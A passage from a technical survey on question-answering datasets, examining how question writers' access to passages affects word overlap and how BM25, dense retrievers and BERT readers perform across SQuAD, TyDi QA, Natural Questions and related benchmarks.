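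The Arabic counts support this. The window count is 32% lower in Arabic than in English in TyDi QA, where Arabic speakers wrote their own questions, but only 15% lower in XQuAD. In MLQA, translators worked on the questions but the passages came from Arabic Wikipedia articles that covered the same content, and the count is 33% lower. Overlap therefore falls least in XQuAD, where translators produced both the questions and the passages. This evidence is only suggestive, because Arabic is the only language besides English with a count for all three datasets, and TyDi QA's English and Arabic questions are different questions by different people. The Russian counts also fit, at 58% below English in TyDi QA and 26% below in XQuAD.

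Comparing counts directly across languages is unwise because they depend on grammar. Clark and colleagues give the Russian question "How far is Uranus from Earth?" The answering text names both planets, but in different grammatical cases than in the question, so a program that compares strings of letters finds no match. In PolQA, the passages from free searching contain 35.6% of a question's lemmas but only 15.5% of its exact word forms. TyDi QA's low counts in Russian and Finnish may be partly due to word endings, which are unrelated to what the writer knew.

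### How questions begin

Clark et al. and Ahmad et al. also counted question words. Their counts for SQuAD differ slightly, presumably because they used different parts of the dataset or different counting rules.

| Question word | TyDi QA (English) | SQuAD (Clark and colleagues) | Natural Questions | SQuAD (Ahmad and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What | 30% | 51% | 15.3% | 47.7% |
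| How | 19% | 12% | 5.0% | 9.3% |
| When | 14% | 8% | 20.3% | 6.2% |
| Where | 14% | 5% | 13.1% | 3.8% |
| Who | 9% | 11% | 32.6% | 9.6% |
| Which | 3% | 5% | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| Why | 1% | 2% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Yes/no | 10% | under 1% | not counted | not counted |

Both answer-unknown datasets have fewer "what" questions than SQuAD and more "when" and "where" questions. This may be because a writer looking at a paragraph can ask "what" about almost any noun phrase in it, while one who starts with only a topic more often asks for basic facts such as a date or a place.

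Other datasets don't support this as a general rule. In *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Dzendzik, Vogel and Foster (2021) surveyed 60 datasets and found that more than half of the questions in WikiQA, which Clark and colleagues list as an information-seeking dataset, begin with "what". Information-seeking datasets also differ from each other. "Who" begins 9% of questions in TyDi QA and 33% in Natural Questions, while "how" begins 19% and 5%. Filtering probably explains part of this difference, because the Natural Questions filters let few "how to" questions through and Ahmad and colleagues then kept only questions with a short answer.

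The difference in yes/no questions has a simpler cause. Every SQuAD answer must be a span of the paragraph, and "yes" is hardly ever a span that answers a question, so SQuAD's writers had no reason to ask yes/no questions even if they were curious about the answers.

### QuAC and CoQA

QuAC and CoQA are more alike than most pairs of datasets because both consist of conversations and allow yes/no answers, but only CoQA's questioners could see the text. *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC* (Yatskar, 2018) examined the questions on 50 randomly chosen passages from each and found that 21.4% in CoQA and 21.1% in QuAC were yes/no questions. The difference in yes/no questions seen between TyDi QA and SQuAD disappears when both datasets allow yes/no answers.

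CoQA and QuAC questions are also close in average length, at 5.5 words and 6.5 tokens, compared with 10 or 11 for SQuAD. CoQA's are shorter, even though its question writers could see the passage and QuAC's could not. Conversation seems to affect length more than seeing the text does, because a questioner can write "he" or just "Where?" and rely on the previous turn. In a sample of 150 CoQA questions, Reddy and colleagues found that about half contained a word such as "he" or "it" that referred back to the conversation, and another fifth depended on the conversation without using such a word.

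Reddy and colleagues also checked these 150 questions for overlap with the rationale, the stretch of text that the answerer highlighted as evidence. Only 29.8% shared at least one content word with it. Another 43.0% paraphrased the rationale, such as a question about whether a dog approached when the text describes it drawing closer. The remaining 27.2% had no cue in the wording and required common sense or inference.

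These are low figures for a passage-seen dataset. TyDi QA's average window count of 0.38 means that at most 38% of its English questions share an uncommon word with the text around the answer. CoQA may therefore have no more overlap than TyDi QA, although the criteria differ and a sample of 150 has a margin of error of about seven points either way. CoQA's automatic prompts to paraphrase may have worked better than SQuAD's general instruction. The pronouns must have helped too, since they replace the names that account for much of the overlap in the Rivera example.

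If about 70% of CoQA's questions share no content word with the evidence, overlap is unlikely to be the main reason systems did well on it. This weakens the argument Clark and colleagues drew from the public rankings, which showed CoQA as mostly solved.

The same figure for QuAC would show whether hiding the text lowered overlap further. Choi and colleagues argue that hiding the text reduces the role of string matching, and it seems very unlikely to increase it. But conversation and pronouns have already removed most of the shared words in CoQA, so any further drop may be small.

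Some differences between the two datasets seem to come from whether the questioner could see the text. *Learn to Resolve Conversational Dependency* (2021) reports that 11% of QuAC questions are "anything else?" questions, such as whether the article has other interesting aspects. In a hand count of 106 CoQA questions, about 3% were of this kind. A questioner who can see the passage can look for the next topic instead of asking. Yatskar found that QuAC's questioners changed topic in 35.4% of questions, compared with 21.6% in CoQA, where questioners more often asked for further detail on the current topic.

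Two other contrasts are less convincing. Yatskar reports that CoQA's questions cover 63% of the sentences in a passage and QuAC's 28%. But a CoQA conversation has about 15 questions and a QuAC conversation about 7, so each question covers roughly 4% of the sentences in both. *Learn to Resolve Conversational Dependency* gives the share of non-factoid questions, those that ask for more than a simple fact, as 54% in QuAC and 38% in CoQA, but these percentages do not measure the same thing. Choi and colleagues got the 54% by labelling 100 questions by hand. The 38% appears to be what remains of Reddy and colleagues' list of answer types after subtracting names, noun phrases, numbers and dates, so it would include all the yes/no questions, many of which ask for simple facts.

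The most useful evidence on how questioners' knowledge affects their questions may come from within QuAC, where students learned a little more about the hidden section from every answer. Choi and colleagues found that yes/no questions became more frequent as conversations went on, which they attribute to how hard it is to write one with very little information. Questions with several acceptable answers became less frequent, which suggests that students started with general questions and moved on to specific ones. This supports the prediction that people who know less ask less specific questions. The questioners, texts and instructions stay the same while knowledge increases, so this is a much closer comparison than any between two datasets, although people may also ask general questions first out of habit.

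### Other differences between the datasets

Question writers who can see the passage can still differ in how much of its wording they reuse, depending on their task. OneStopQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about *Guardian* articles, and its questions are tied so closely to particular paragraphs that the writers must have read them. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (Hadar, Shubi and colleagues, 2025) compares it with SQuAD. The passages are of similar length, about 110 and 120 words, and questions in both average 10 words. In OneStopQA, 46% of the question's words also appear in the passage, compared with 53% in SQuAD. For content words, the figures are 38% and 49%. Hadar and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of question, because OneStopQA readers usually have to infer the answer rather than find it word for word.

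Ahmad and colleagues compared each SQuAD question with one sentence and found 32% overlap, while Hadar and colleagues compared each question with the whole paragraph and found 53%. Much of the increase is due to the larger amount of text. An overlap percentage is therefore not very informative without the length of the text, and comparing the figure for a 120-word SQuAD paragraph with the figure for a complete Wikipedia article would be misleading.

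Total overlap also doesn't show whether the shared words point to the answer. Hadar and colleagues split each OneStopQA paragraph into the part that a reader needs to answer the question and the rest. The necessary part contained 34% of the question's words and the rest contained 28%. The gap was wider for content words, at 28.5% and 15.3%. In PolQA, the passages that the software proposed but annotators judged irrelevant contained 47.9% of the question's lemmas, nearly as many as the 51.5% in the relevant ones. A program that counted shared words would therefore often choose the wrong passage in PolQA, despite the high overlap.

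Question writers differ in more than what they have read. Dzendzik and colleagues surveyed 60 datasets and found that crowdworkers helped create 37 of them, while others relied on subject experts or on text that users had written for their own purposes. The datasets also differ in topic. QuAC's articles are mostly about people, CoQA includes children's stories and school exams, and TyDi QA's writers could ask about anything. One asked in Bengali what sapodilla, a tropical fruit, tastes like. Adjusting for question length doesn't remove these differences, and a handful of datasets is too few to adjust for all of them at once.

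None of the comparisons separates the effect of knowing the answer from the effect of seeing the passage. SQuAD's writers knew the answer and saw the passage, while the writers of TyDi QA and Natural Questions did neither. PolQA's quiz writers knew the answers without having the chosen passages in front of them, but PolQA's overlap figures are for Polish and cannot be compared with English ones. Rybak and colleagues describe another Polish dataset, PoQuAD, as an equivalent of SQuAD. Applying their lemma count to PoQuAD would allow a comparison, within one language, between writers who knew the answer and saw the passage and writers who only knew the answer.

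DuoRC, another dataset in Dzendzik and colleagues' survey, would allow an even closer test. It pairs two descriptions of the same film, one from Wikipedia and one from the film database IMDb. People wrote questions from one description, and the other became the passage that a program has to read. Researchers could cut both descriptions to the same length and count each question's overlap with each. The writer, question and film would be the same, so the only planned difference would be whether the writer had seen the text.

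## Retrieval tests: when matching words is enough to find the answer

Counting shared words shows how closely a question resembles its passage, but not whether that helps a program find the answer. In PolQA, irrelevant passages contained nearly as many of the question's words as relevant ones. In a retrieval test, researchers take away the paragraph that came with a question, and the program has to find a passage containing the answer among millions from Wikipedia. A word that appears in thousands of passages is little help, but a rare name may be enough to pick out the right one. If people who saw the passage borrowed its distinctive words, a program that only matches words should do unusually well on their questions.

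Some SQuAD questions are also harder to understand without their paragraph, such as the one about motoring clubs and "the divide". In a retrieval test, a question written with the paragraph in view is therefore harder to answer if it relies on that paragraph for context, although any words copied from the paragraph make it easier to find.

### How BM25 and dense retrieval rank passages

BM25 scores every passage against the question and returns those with the highest scores. For a question q and a passage d,

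score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, d) × (k₁ + 1) / [f(t, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / L)].

The sum runs over the words t in the question. The number of times t occurs in the passage is f(t, d), the passage's length is |d|, and L is the average length of all passages. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. If there are N passages and n(t) of them contain t, a common version is

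IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5)).

The constant k₁ controls how quickly repetitions of a word stop adding to the score, and b controls how much length lowers a passage's score. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, set k₁ to 0.9 and b to 0.4 for 21 million Wikipedia passages.

Suppose a program with these settings receives the SQuAD question "What causes precipitation to fall?" One passage of average length is about rain and uses "precipitation" twice and "fall" once. Another is about the end of the Roman Empire and uses "causes" twice and "fall" three times. The word frequencies below are invented, and the table leaves out "what" and "to", which are too common to matter much.

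| Word | Passages containing it | IDF | Points for the rain passage | Points for the Rome passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| precipitation | 21,000 | 6.91 | 9.05 | 0 |
| causes | 210,000 | 4.61 | 0 | 6.03 |
| fall | 1,050,000 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4.38 |
| Total | | | 12.05 | 10.41 |

The rain passage ranks first because "precipitation" is a rare word. If the writer had asked why rain comes down, the question would have contained neither of the two matching words.

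Dense retrieval compares vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of words. One neural network, E_Q, turns the question into a vector, and another, E_P, does the same for every passage in advance. The score is the inner product of the two vectors, which the program calculates by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results:

sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p).

Training adjusts the networks so that a passage p⁺ that answers the question scores higher than passages p⁻ that do not. Karpukhin and colleagues did this by minimising

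−log [e^sim(q, p⁺) / (e^sim(q, p⁺) + Σ e^sim(q, p⁻))].

With a dense retriever, the question and passage don't need to share words. In an example from Karpukhin et al. (2020), the question asks who the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* is, and the passage calls Sauron a "villain". BM25 doesn't count these two terms as a match, but a dense retriever can learn to place them close together. However, their system has to represent each 100-word passage with a single vector of 768 numbers, which can fail to preserve an unusual name.

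BM25 also ignores word order. Chen, Lakhotia and colleagues (2021), in *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval*, shuffled the words of questions from Natural Questions. BM25 found an answer among its top 20 passages for 62.3% of questions both before and after shuffling, while a dense retriever fell from 77.4% to 69.4%. Shuffling cut the dense retriever's lead from 15.1 points to 7.1, so roughly half of that lead on this dataset depended on word order.

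### Lee and colleagues' comparison

Researchers usually cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues, who split English Wikipedia into just over 13 million blocks of text. They reduced five datasets to only the questions and their accepted answers. For each question, a retriever selected blocks, and a reading component built on the language model BERT chose a span from them as the answer. Lee and colleagues tested two retrievers, BM25 and a dense retriever of their own, with the same kind of reading component.

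They first trained the dense retriever to match a sentence with the text that had surrounded it. For example, given a sentence about animals that are slower than horses but have great stamina, the retriever has to pick the text about zebras, even though the sentence never mentions them. They then trained it further on each dataset's questions and answers. The table gives exact match as a percentage. "Development" refers to questions that researchers use to check a system while building it.

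| Dataset | Writer knew the answer | BM25, development | Dense, development | BM25, test | Dense, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | no | 24.8 | 31.3 | 26.5 | 33.3 |
| WebQuestions | no | 20.8 | 38.5 | 17.7 | 36.4 |
| CuratedTrec | no | 27.1 | 36.8 | 21.3 | 30.1 |
| TriviaQA | yes | 47.2 | 45.1 | 47.1 | 45.0 |
| SQuAD | yes | 28.1 | 26.5 | 33.2 | 20.2 |

Dense retrieval beat BM25 by 7 to 19 points on test questions from the three datasets whose question writers didn't know the answers, while BM25 did better on the two whose writers did. Lee and colleagues concluded that BM25 is sufficient when question writers already know the answer, but that learned retrieval is crucial when they are looking for it.

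The scores don't fully support Clark and colleagues' later summary of this result, that word matching easily defeats datasets whose writers saw the answer. With BM25, the system got two-thirds of the SQuAD test questions wrong and scored only 6.7 points higher than on Natural Questions. The experiment shows which retriever did better on each dataset, but the better one didn't necessarily do well.

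Shared words also matter for questions written by people who didn't know the answer. In the sentence-matching task, Lee and colleagues removed the sentence from its surrounding text 90% of the time and left it in otherwise, so that the retriever would also learn to match words. When they always removed it, exact match on Natural Questions fell by almost 10 points. When they never removed it, the score fell by 6 points, to about the level of BM25. The retriever that did best on these real search queries therefore used word matching but did not rely on it alone.

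### The 536 articles

The 13-point gap on SQuAD's test questions is the most striking result against dense retrieval, but the gap is only 1.6 points on the development questions. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy from development to test to the fact that SQuAD's roughly 100,000 questions all come from 536 articles. Training on these questions exposes a retriever to the same few articles repeatedly and teaches it little about the rest of Wikipedia.

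The development and test questions differ in a way that fits this explanation. SQuAD's official test set is hidden, so Lee and colleagues tested on its original development set and held out a random tenth of the training questions for development. These held-out questions were about articles the retriever had trained on, but the test questions were about articles outside its training data, because Rajpurkar and colleagues had divided SQuAD by article.

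Both gaps reflect more than the effect of wording. The 1.6-point gap probably makes dense retrieval look better than it is, because the retriever had already been trained on the articles, and the 13-point gap partly reflects its narrow training. BM25's score may have risen from 28.1 to 33.2 because SQuAD's original development questions have several reference answers each, which makes an exact match easier. This also raised the dense retriever's score, so its true decline was probably larger than the 6.3 points in the table.

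Lee and colleagues strongly advised researchers to stop using SQuAD to train and evaluate systems that learn to retrieve. Many seem to have stopped, which makes it harder to track how the gap changed.

### A stronger dense retriever

Karpukhin and colleagues tested the same five datasets a year later with a dense retriever called DPR. They measured top-20 accuracy, the percentage of questions for which at least one of the first 20 passages contains an accepted answer. This measure can overcount successes because a passage can contain the right string by accident. On Natural Questions, DPR reached 78.4% and BM25 reached 59.1%. On SQuAD, DPR reached only 63.2%, while BM25 reached 68.8%.

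"Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering" conjectures two reasons why its dense retriever did worse than BM25 on SQuAD. The first is that the question writers had seen the passages, so their questions share many words with them, which gives BM25 a clear advantage. The second is that the questions came from a small number of articles, which makes the training examples very unrepresentative. The paper reports no experiment to separate the two.

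The BM25 scores in this comparison were too low. *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2021) reports almost the same results for DPR, but higher BM25 scores on all five datasets. The next table uses these higher BM25 scores. The middle column is from Karpukhin and colleagues, and the last column is Ma and colleagues' result for a single retriever trained on every dataset except SQuAD.

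| Dataset | BM25 | DPR trained on that dataset | DPR trained on the four datasets other than SQuAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 62.9 | 78.4 | 79.5 |
| WebQuestions | 62.4 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| CuratedTrec | 80.7 | 79.8 | 88.8 |
| TriviaQA | 76.4 | 79.4 | 78.9 |
| SQuAD | 71.1 | 63.2 | 52.0 |

The correction reduces DPR's lead over BM25 on TriviaQA from 12.5 points to 3.0. Lee and colleagues had found BM25 narrowly ahead on TriviaQA, so that result depended on their particular dense retriever. They had compressed each block into only 128 numbers, and noted that a vector that short cannot represent every word precisely.

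BM25 scores highest on CuratedTrec, whose questions come from real searches, and higher on TriviaQA than on SQuAD, whose question writers had seen the passage. If word matching solved exactly the questions written that way, SQuAD would have the highest score, so BM25's scores do not track what the writers knew. Differences in how easily an answer turns up by chance could explain some of this.

The last column also fits poorly with the explanation based on SQuAD's articles. The retriever that never trained on those articles scored 11 points lower on SQuAD than the one that trained on them. Narrow training data cannot have harmed a retriever that did not use it, although Ma and colleagues say its poor result was expected because SQuAD draws on so few articles. Either the retriever needed practice with questions like SQuAD's, or it was bad at something those questions require.

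Chen and colleagues trained a second dense retriever to imitate BM25, using 37 million random Wikipedia sentences as training queries, and combined its vectors with DPR's. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 73.0% on SQuAD, but by only 3.5 points on Natural Questions and 3.7 on TriviaQA. They tuned the balance between the two retrievers on development questions, but otherwise the improvement came from better word matching. This is good evidence for the overlap explanation, at least for a retriever that has not been trained on SQuAD.

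### What TriviaQA shows about specificity

TriviaQA can help show whether word matching works on SQuAD because question writers copied the passage or because they named things precisely. But the table above is not a fair test, because the retriever in its last column was trained on TriviaQA and not on SQuAD.

Two other papers tested retrievers trained on neither. *Questions Are All You Need to Train a Dense Passage Retriever* (Sachan, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) introduced ART, a method that judges a retrieved passage by how well a language model can reconstruct the question from it. *Relevance-guided Supervision for OpenQA with ColBERT* (Khattab, Potts and Zaharia, 2020) tested ColBERT, which keeps a separate vector for every word. The figures show how many points each retriever was ahead of BM25 in top-20 accuracy, and are negative where BM25 was better. MS MARCO is a large set of Bing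 search queries.

| Retriever and training questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA | SQuAD | EntityQuestions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPR, Natural Questions | +6.4 | −7.4 | −22.2 | −21.5 |
| ART, Natural Questions | +11.0 | +3.4 | −3.1 | −6.9 |
| ART, MS MARCO | +12.4 | +1.6 | −2.7 | +4.1 |
| ColBERT, MS MARCO | not reported | +3.0 | +5.1 | not reported |

In the first three rows, TriviaQA falls between WebQuestions and SQuAD, as expected if knowing the answer and seeing the passage both make word matching more useful. DPR loses 14 points from WebQuestions to TriviaQA and another 15 from TriviaQA to SQuAD. These drops are not reliable estimates of the two effects, because WebQuestions and Natural Questions both come from Google users, and a retriever trained on one should adapt easily to the other whatever the wording.

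EntityQuestions is a dataset of simple questions about named people, places and things. The questions were made by putting facts from a database into templates, so no writer was copying from a passage. DPR still does worse than BM25 on them, by almost as much as on SQuAD. A large advantage for BM25 therefore does not prove that writers borrowed words from the text, because precise names can also produce one.

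An example from Natural Questions illustrates the same point. A user asked when "diary of a wimpy kid double down" was published. Lee and colleagues' system found the passage about that book and the correct date in 2016 when it used BM25, but it found a passage about the series and gave a date in 2007 when it used their dense retriever. The user knew the exact title, though presumably not the answer.

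Dense retrieval did better when the words a question shared with a passage were misleading. The system using BM25 was asked how many senators each US state has, found a passage about Georgia's own senate, and answered 56, whereas with the dense retriever it answered two. Short questions made of common words, like this one, may explain much of dense retrieval's lead on datasets whose question writers didn't know the answer.

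### Whether stronger retrievers have closed the gap

Dense retrievers overtook BM25 on SQuAD within about a year of Lee and colleagues' paper. After training on SQuAD, ColBERT reached 83.7% top-20 accuracy, compared with 71.4% for BM25 in the same experiment. For each word in the question, ColBERT finds the most similar word in the passage, and it adds up these similarities:

score(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ),

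where qᵢ is the vector for the question's i-th word and dⱼ is the vector for the passage's j-th word. This is close to BM25's method of looking for each question word in turn, except that "villain" can partly match "bad guy". ColBERT still beat BM25 by 5 points when it had trained only on MS MARCO, so it did not need to have seen SQuAD's articles.

Retrievers with a single vector per passage also caught up with BM25, but with more difficulty. Sachan and colleagues report 73.1% for an improved version of DPR and 75.3% for ART, both trained on SQuAD questions, against 71.1% for BM25. When ART was trained on other datasets, its best result was 69.6%. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to lexical overlap, which they say puts dense retrievers at a disadvantage, especially on datasets the retrievers were not trained on.

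SQuAD scores for later retrievers are scarce. Sachan and colleagues' main comparison lacks them for six of the nine retrievers trained on labelled passages. Natural Questions is still commonly used, and learned retrievers' lead over BM25 has grown on it. *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026) reports scores of 0.305 for BM25, 0.465 for DPR and 0.586 for SPLADE-v3, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards placing relevant passages near the top. SPLADE-v3 represents texts by weighted words, as BM25 does, but learns the weights. Learning therefore helps on real search queries even when the retriever still uses words as its basic unit.

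These results weaken the conclusion that BM25 is sufficient when question writers know the answer. ColBERT found answers to more questions than BM25 did, by 12 percentage points on SQuAD and 8 on TriviaQA. Its lead was larger on Natural Questions, at 21 points, so answer-known and answer-unknown datasets still differ. BM25's earlier win depended on comparing it with dense retrievers that were poor at matching exact words.

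### Changing the wording of the question

Comparisons between datasets always involve different questions and answers. A more direct test is to reword a question and search the same passages again with the same retriever. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepRetrieval*, did this while developing a system that rewrites queries. They asked six language models to rewrite questions for BM25, most of them both with and without written reasoning, which gave eleven sets of results. These are the top-20 accuracies for the original questions and for the versions that GPT-4o wrote with reasoning:

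| Dataset | Original questions | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Change | Sets of results that improved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 63.0 | 72.2 | +9.2 | 11 of 11 |
| TriviaQA | 76.4 | 80.5 | +4.1 | 7 of 11 |
| SQuAD | 71.1 | 64.4 | −6.7 | 0 of 11 |

Rewriting always helped on Natural Questions and always hurt on SQuAD, with TriviaQA in between. This would make sense if SQuAD's writers had already used many of the passage's words, so that rewriting was more likely to remove matching words than to add them. Jiang and colleagues also trained a small model to write queries that BM25 handles well. It gained 9.7 points on Natural Questions but only 1.8 on SQuAD, which suggests that SQuAD's original wording was already close to the best for BM25.

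The rewriting models could add words as well as replace them. A model that has memorized the answer can put it in the query, which would inflate the gains on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Adding the answer cannot explain the losses on SQuAD, but missing context in the questions might. If a question mentions "the divide" without specifying which one, the model may add words that lead BM25 to the wrong article. A stricter test would replace the question's ordinary words with synonyms, keep its names and add nothing.

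Names may preserve much of BM25's advantage even when questions are paraphrased. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, tested about 150 paraphrased questions on a collection of invented company documents. BM25 still scored 63.9, against 51.8 for a small, recent dense retriever. They attribute BM25's advantage on this collection to the precise terms in its questions and to decoy documents on the right subject but with the wrong facts.

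## Reading tests with the right passage supplied

When a program has to search Wikipedia, a rare word that appears in both the question and the answering passage can decide whether it finds the passage. That advantage might disappear if the program is given the right passage, because it then only has to work out which of a hundred or so words answer the question. But if it does this by finding the question's words in the passage and picking a nearby name or date, questions written by someone who had seen the passage should still be easier.

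The experiments that test this mostly date from 2018 to 2022 and use models that are tiny by today's standards, usually BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The scores show how those models read and are now mainly of historical interest, but each comparison would have the same strengths and weaknesses with a newer model.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

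Clark and colleagues made a simplified version of TyDi QA, in which the model receives the gold passage instead of the whole article and every question has an answer. They used multilingual BERT, a version of BERT that had learned from text in many languages, and trained it further in two ways. One model practised on TyDi QA's own questions in nine languages, and the other on about 100,000 English questions from SQuAD. Both then answered TyDi QA questions. These are some of the F1 scores:

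| Language | Trained on TyDi QA | Trained on SQuAD | Difference | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 76.8 | 73.4 | 3.4 | 84.2 |
| Russian | 76.2 | 64.4 | 11.8 | 96.3 |
| Arabic | 81.7 | 60.3 | 21.4 | 85.8 |
| Telugu | 83.3 | 49.3 | 34.0 | 97.1 |
| Average of the eight languages other than English | 79.0 | 56.4 | 22.6 | 90.9 |

The model trained on SQuAD had no training in answering questions in any of those eight languages, so the average difference of 22.6 points doesn't show on its own that SQuAD is poor preparation for answer-unknown questions. If the style of the questions were the main problem, the difference should be fairly similar across languages, but it ranges from 3.4 points to 34. Lexical overlap doesn't explain the range either. Telugu and Russian have the two lowest window counts in TyDi QA, yet Telugu has the largest difference and Russian the smallest outside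 English.

Clark and colleagues note that their SQuAD-trained model scored only somewhat lower on TyDi QA than a similar model had scored on XQuAD, the translated sample of SQuAD. XQuAD's questions come from annotators who had seen the passage, so the low scores there must have a cause other than how the questions were written, most likely the change of language.

The English row is a better test of question style. In it, the SQuAD-trained model reached 96% of the score of the model trained on TyDi QA. Without question-answering training, BERT would score close to zero, because the part of it that selects an answer starts with random settings. BERT therefore learned nearly as much from SQuAD as from TyDi QA. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion Clark and colleagues draw from the row, that SQuAD-style questions have "very limited value" for training a model to answer questions like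 TyDi QA's. The SQuAD-trained model was still 10.8 points behind people, and training on TyDi QA closed about a third of that gap.

The amount of training data is a better argument for their conclusion. TyDi QA has 9,211 English training questions, and only about 42% of the dataset's English questions have a short answer, which leaves fewer than 4,000. Training on this small number of questions of the right sort worked better than training on a much larger number from SQuAD. However, the TyDi QA model was also trained on tens of thousands of questions in other languages, which may have improved its performance in English.

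The English test is also small. TyDi QA has 1,031 English development questions, of which roughly 430 have a short answer, so 3.4 points equals about 15 questions changing from completely wrong to completely right. Clark and colleagues averaged five training runs, which reduces the effect of chance in training but not in the choice of test questions. Even a reliable difference wouldn't be due only to wording, because a model trained on TyDi QA also learns its mix of topics and question types and its guidelines on how short an answer should be.

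Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, ran a larger test of this kind entirely in English. They trained five copies of BERT-base, each on a different dataset, and tested every copy on all five. For Natural Questions, they supplied only the paragraph that annotators had chosen as the long answer. They also removed the conversation from QuAC, so that the model saw each question on its own. These are the F1 scores:

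| Trained on | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD | 75.6 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| TriviaQA | 49.8 | 58.7 | 42.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 46.3 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 24.7 |
| QuAC | 39.4 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 13.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 60.1 |

The model trained on SQuAD scored 24.8 points lower on Natural Questions than the one trained on Natural Questions, and the model trained on Natural Questions scored 22.1 points lower on SQuAD than the one trained on SQuAD. These similar losses suggest that the datasets differ without one being clearly harder. If SQuAD were simply an easier version of the same task, the model trained on Natural Questions should have scored well on it.

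The results don't group by what the question writers knew, either. NewsQA's writers hadn't read the article, and the writers of QuAC and Natural Questions hadn't seen the text containing the answer, so training on either of those two should prepare a model well for NewsQA. The model trained on QuAC scored 13.8 on NewsQA and the one trained on Natural Questions scored 24.7, while the one trained on SQuAD scored 41.1.

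These losses are far larger than the 3.4 points in TyDi QA's English test, probably in part because Sen and Saffari included questions with no answer. They used SQuAD 2.0, a later version in which about half of the development questions are unanswerable. A model learns from its training data how often to decline to answer, so one trained on another dataset could lose many points on SQuAD 2.0 even if it understood the passages and the wording of the questions.

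### Natural Questions when the paragraph is known

Sen and Saffari also counted how many of their five models answered each question correctly. In both SQuAD and Natural Questions, at least three models got the right answer on more than half of the questions. By this measure, when models are given the right paragraph, the real search queries in Natural Questions are about as easy as the SQuAD questions, which people wrote while looking at the paragraph.

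One reason is that the paragraph may contain only one plausible answer. When Sen and Saffari deleted everything except the first word of each test question, F1 on Natural Questions fell from 73.5 to 50.3, so the model kept about two-thirds of its score when given only a word such as "who" or "when". On SQuAD, F1 fell from 75.6 to 22.8. They then tried a rule, with no reading model, that answered "who" with the first person named in the passage, "when" with the first date, and so on. It scored 35.9 on Natural Questions and 30.0 on SQuAD.

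The comparison with SQuAD is rough because many SQuAD questions are unanswerable, but the result for Natural Questions makes sense. About half of its questions that have a single short answer begin with "who" or "when", and the paragraphs that Sen and Saffari supplied average only 96 words. If a paragraph mentions just one date, a "when" question about it can be easy even if the two share few words. People who type questions into Google don't know which paragraph will answer them, so they can't avoid asking such easy questions. A SQuAD writer could see that a paragraph contained several dates and ask about one of them.

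### Accuracy at different levels of overlap

A comparison within one dataset avoids many of these problems. Shinoda and colleagues measured overlap as the share of a question's words that also occur in the passage, and split SQuAD's questions into two groups at an overlap of 0.3. They trained BERT on the original SQuAD, in which every question has an answer, and compared its exact-match scores on the two groups. BERT-large is a version of BERT with 340 million parameters.

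| Model and test | Overlap of 0.3 or less | Overlap above 0.3 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base, development questions | 72.3 | 80.7 | 8.4 |
| BERT-base, test questions | 70.9 | 73.2 | 2.3 |
| BERT-large, development questions | 78.7 | 87.1 | 8.3 |
| BERT-large, test questions | 77.9 | 79.3 | 1.4 |

Low-overlap questions are harder in every row, but the difference is much smaller on the test questions. Judging from the overall averages, the low-overlap group contains only about 5% of the development questions (roughly 500) and 7% of the test questions (roughly 800). With so few questions, a two-point difference could easily be due to chance, though an eight-point difference could not.

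These figures give a rough estimate of how much shared wording raised SQuAD scores. If every question were as hard as those in the low-overlap group, BERT-base's score would drop by 8.0 points on the development questions and 2.2 on the test questions. The model would still answer more than 70% of the questions exactly right.

Even this may overstate the effect of wording, because low-overlap questions often differ in other ways. For example, one question asks in what arena, aside from recreational use, iPods have found use. BERT-base answered "entertainment", but the correct answer was "business". To answer correctly, the model has to recognise that recreation means entertainment here and that "aside from" excludes it. Replacing "recreational" with "entertainment" would make the question easier, but the model could still miss the exclusion. *Why Do Neural Language Models Still Need Commonsense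 Knowledge* (2022) also found a correlation, like the comparison by Shinoda and colleagues: answerable SQuAD questions were harder when their wording was less similar to the passage. It attributed this to the background knowledge needed to connect the two.

Sen and Saffari also inserted "really", "definitely" or "actually" before the main verb of each question, which leaves the meaning and the useful matching words unchanged. BERT's F1 fell by 6.1 points on SQuAD and 5.9 on Natural Questions. Since a small wording change that had little to do with overlap lowered scores this much, a gap of a few points between groups of questions is weak evidence that BERT relied on matching.

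Shinoda and colleagues also tried to make BERT better at low-overlap questions by changing its training data. In each SQuAD training question, they replaced the words shared with the passage, except very common ones, with random synonyms from a dictionary database. They kept the new question if it overlapped less with the passage. "What is heresy mainly at odds with?" became a question about heterodoxy, and "How many documents remain classified?" became the ungrammatical "How many text file remain classified?" This added about 70,000 questions.

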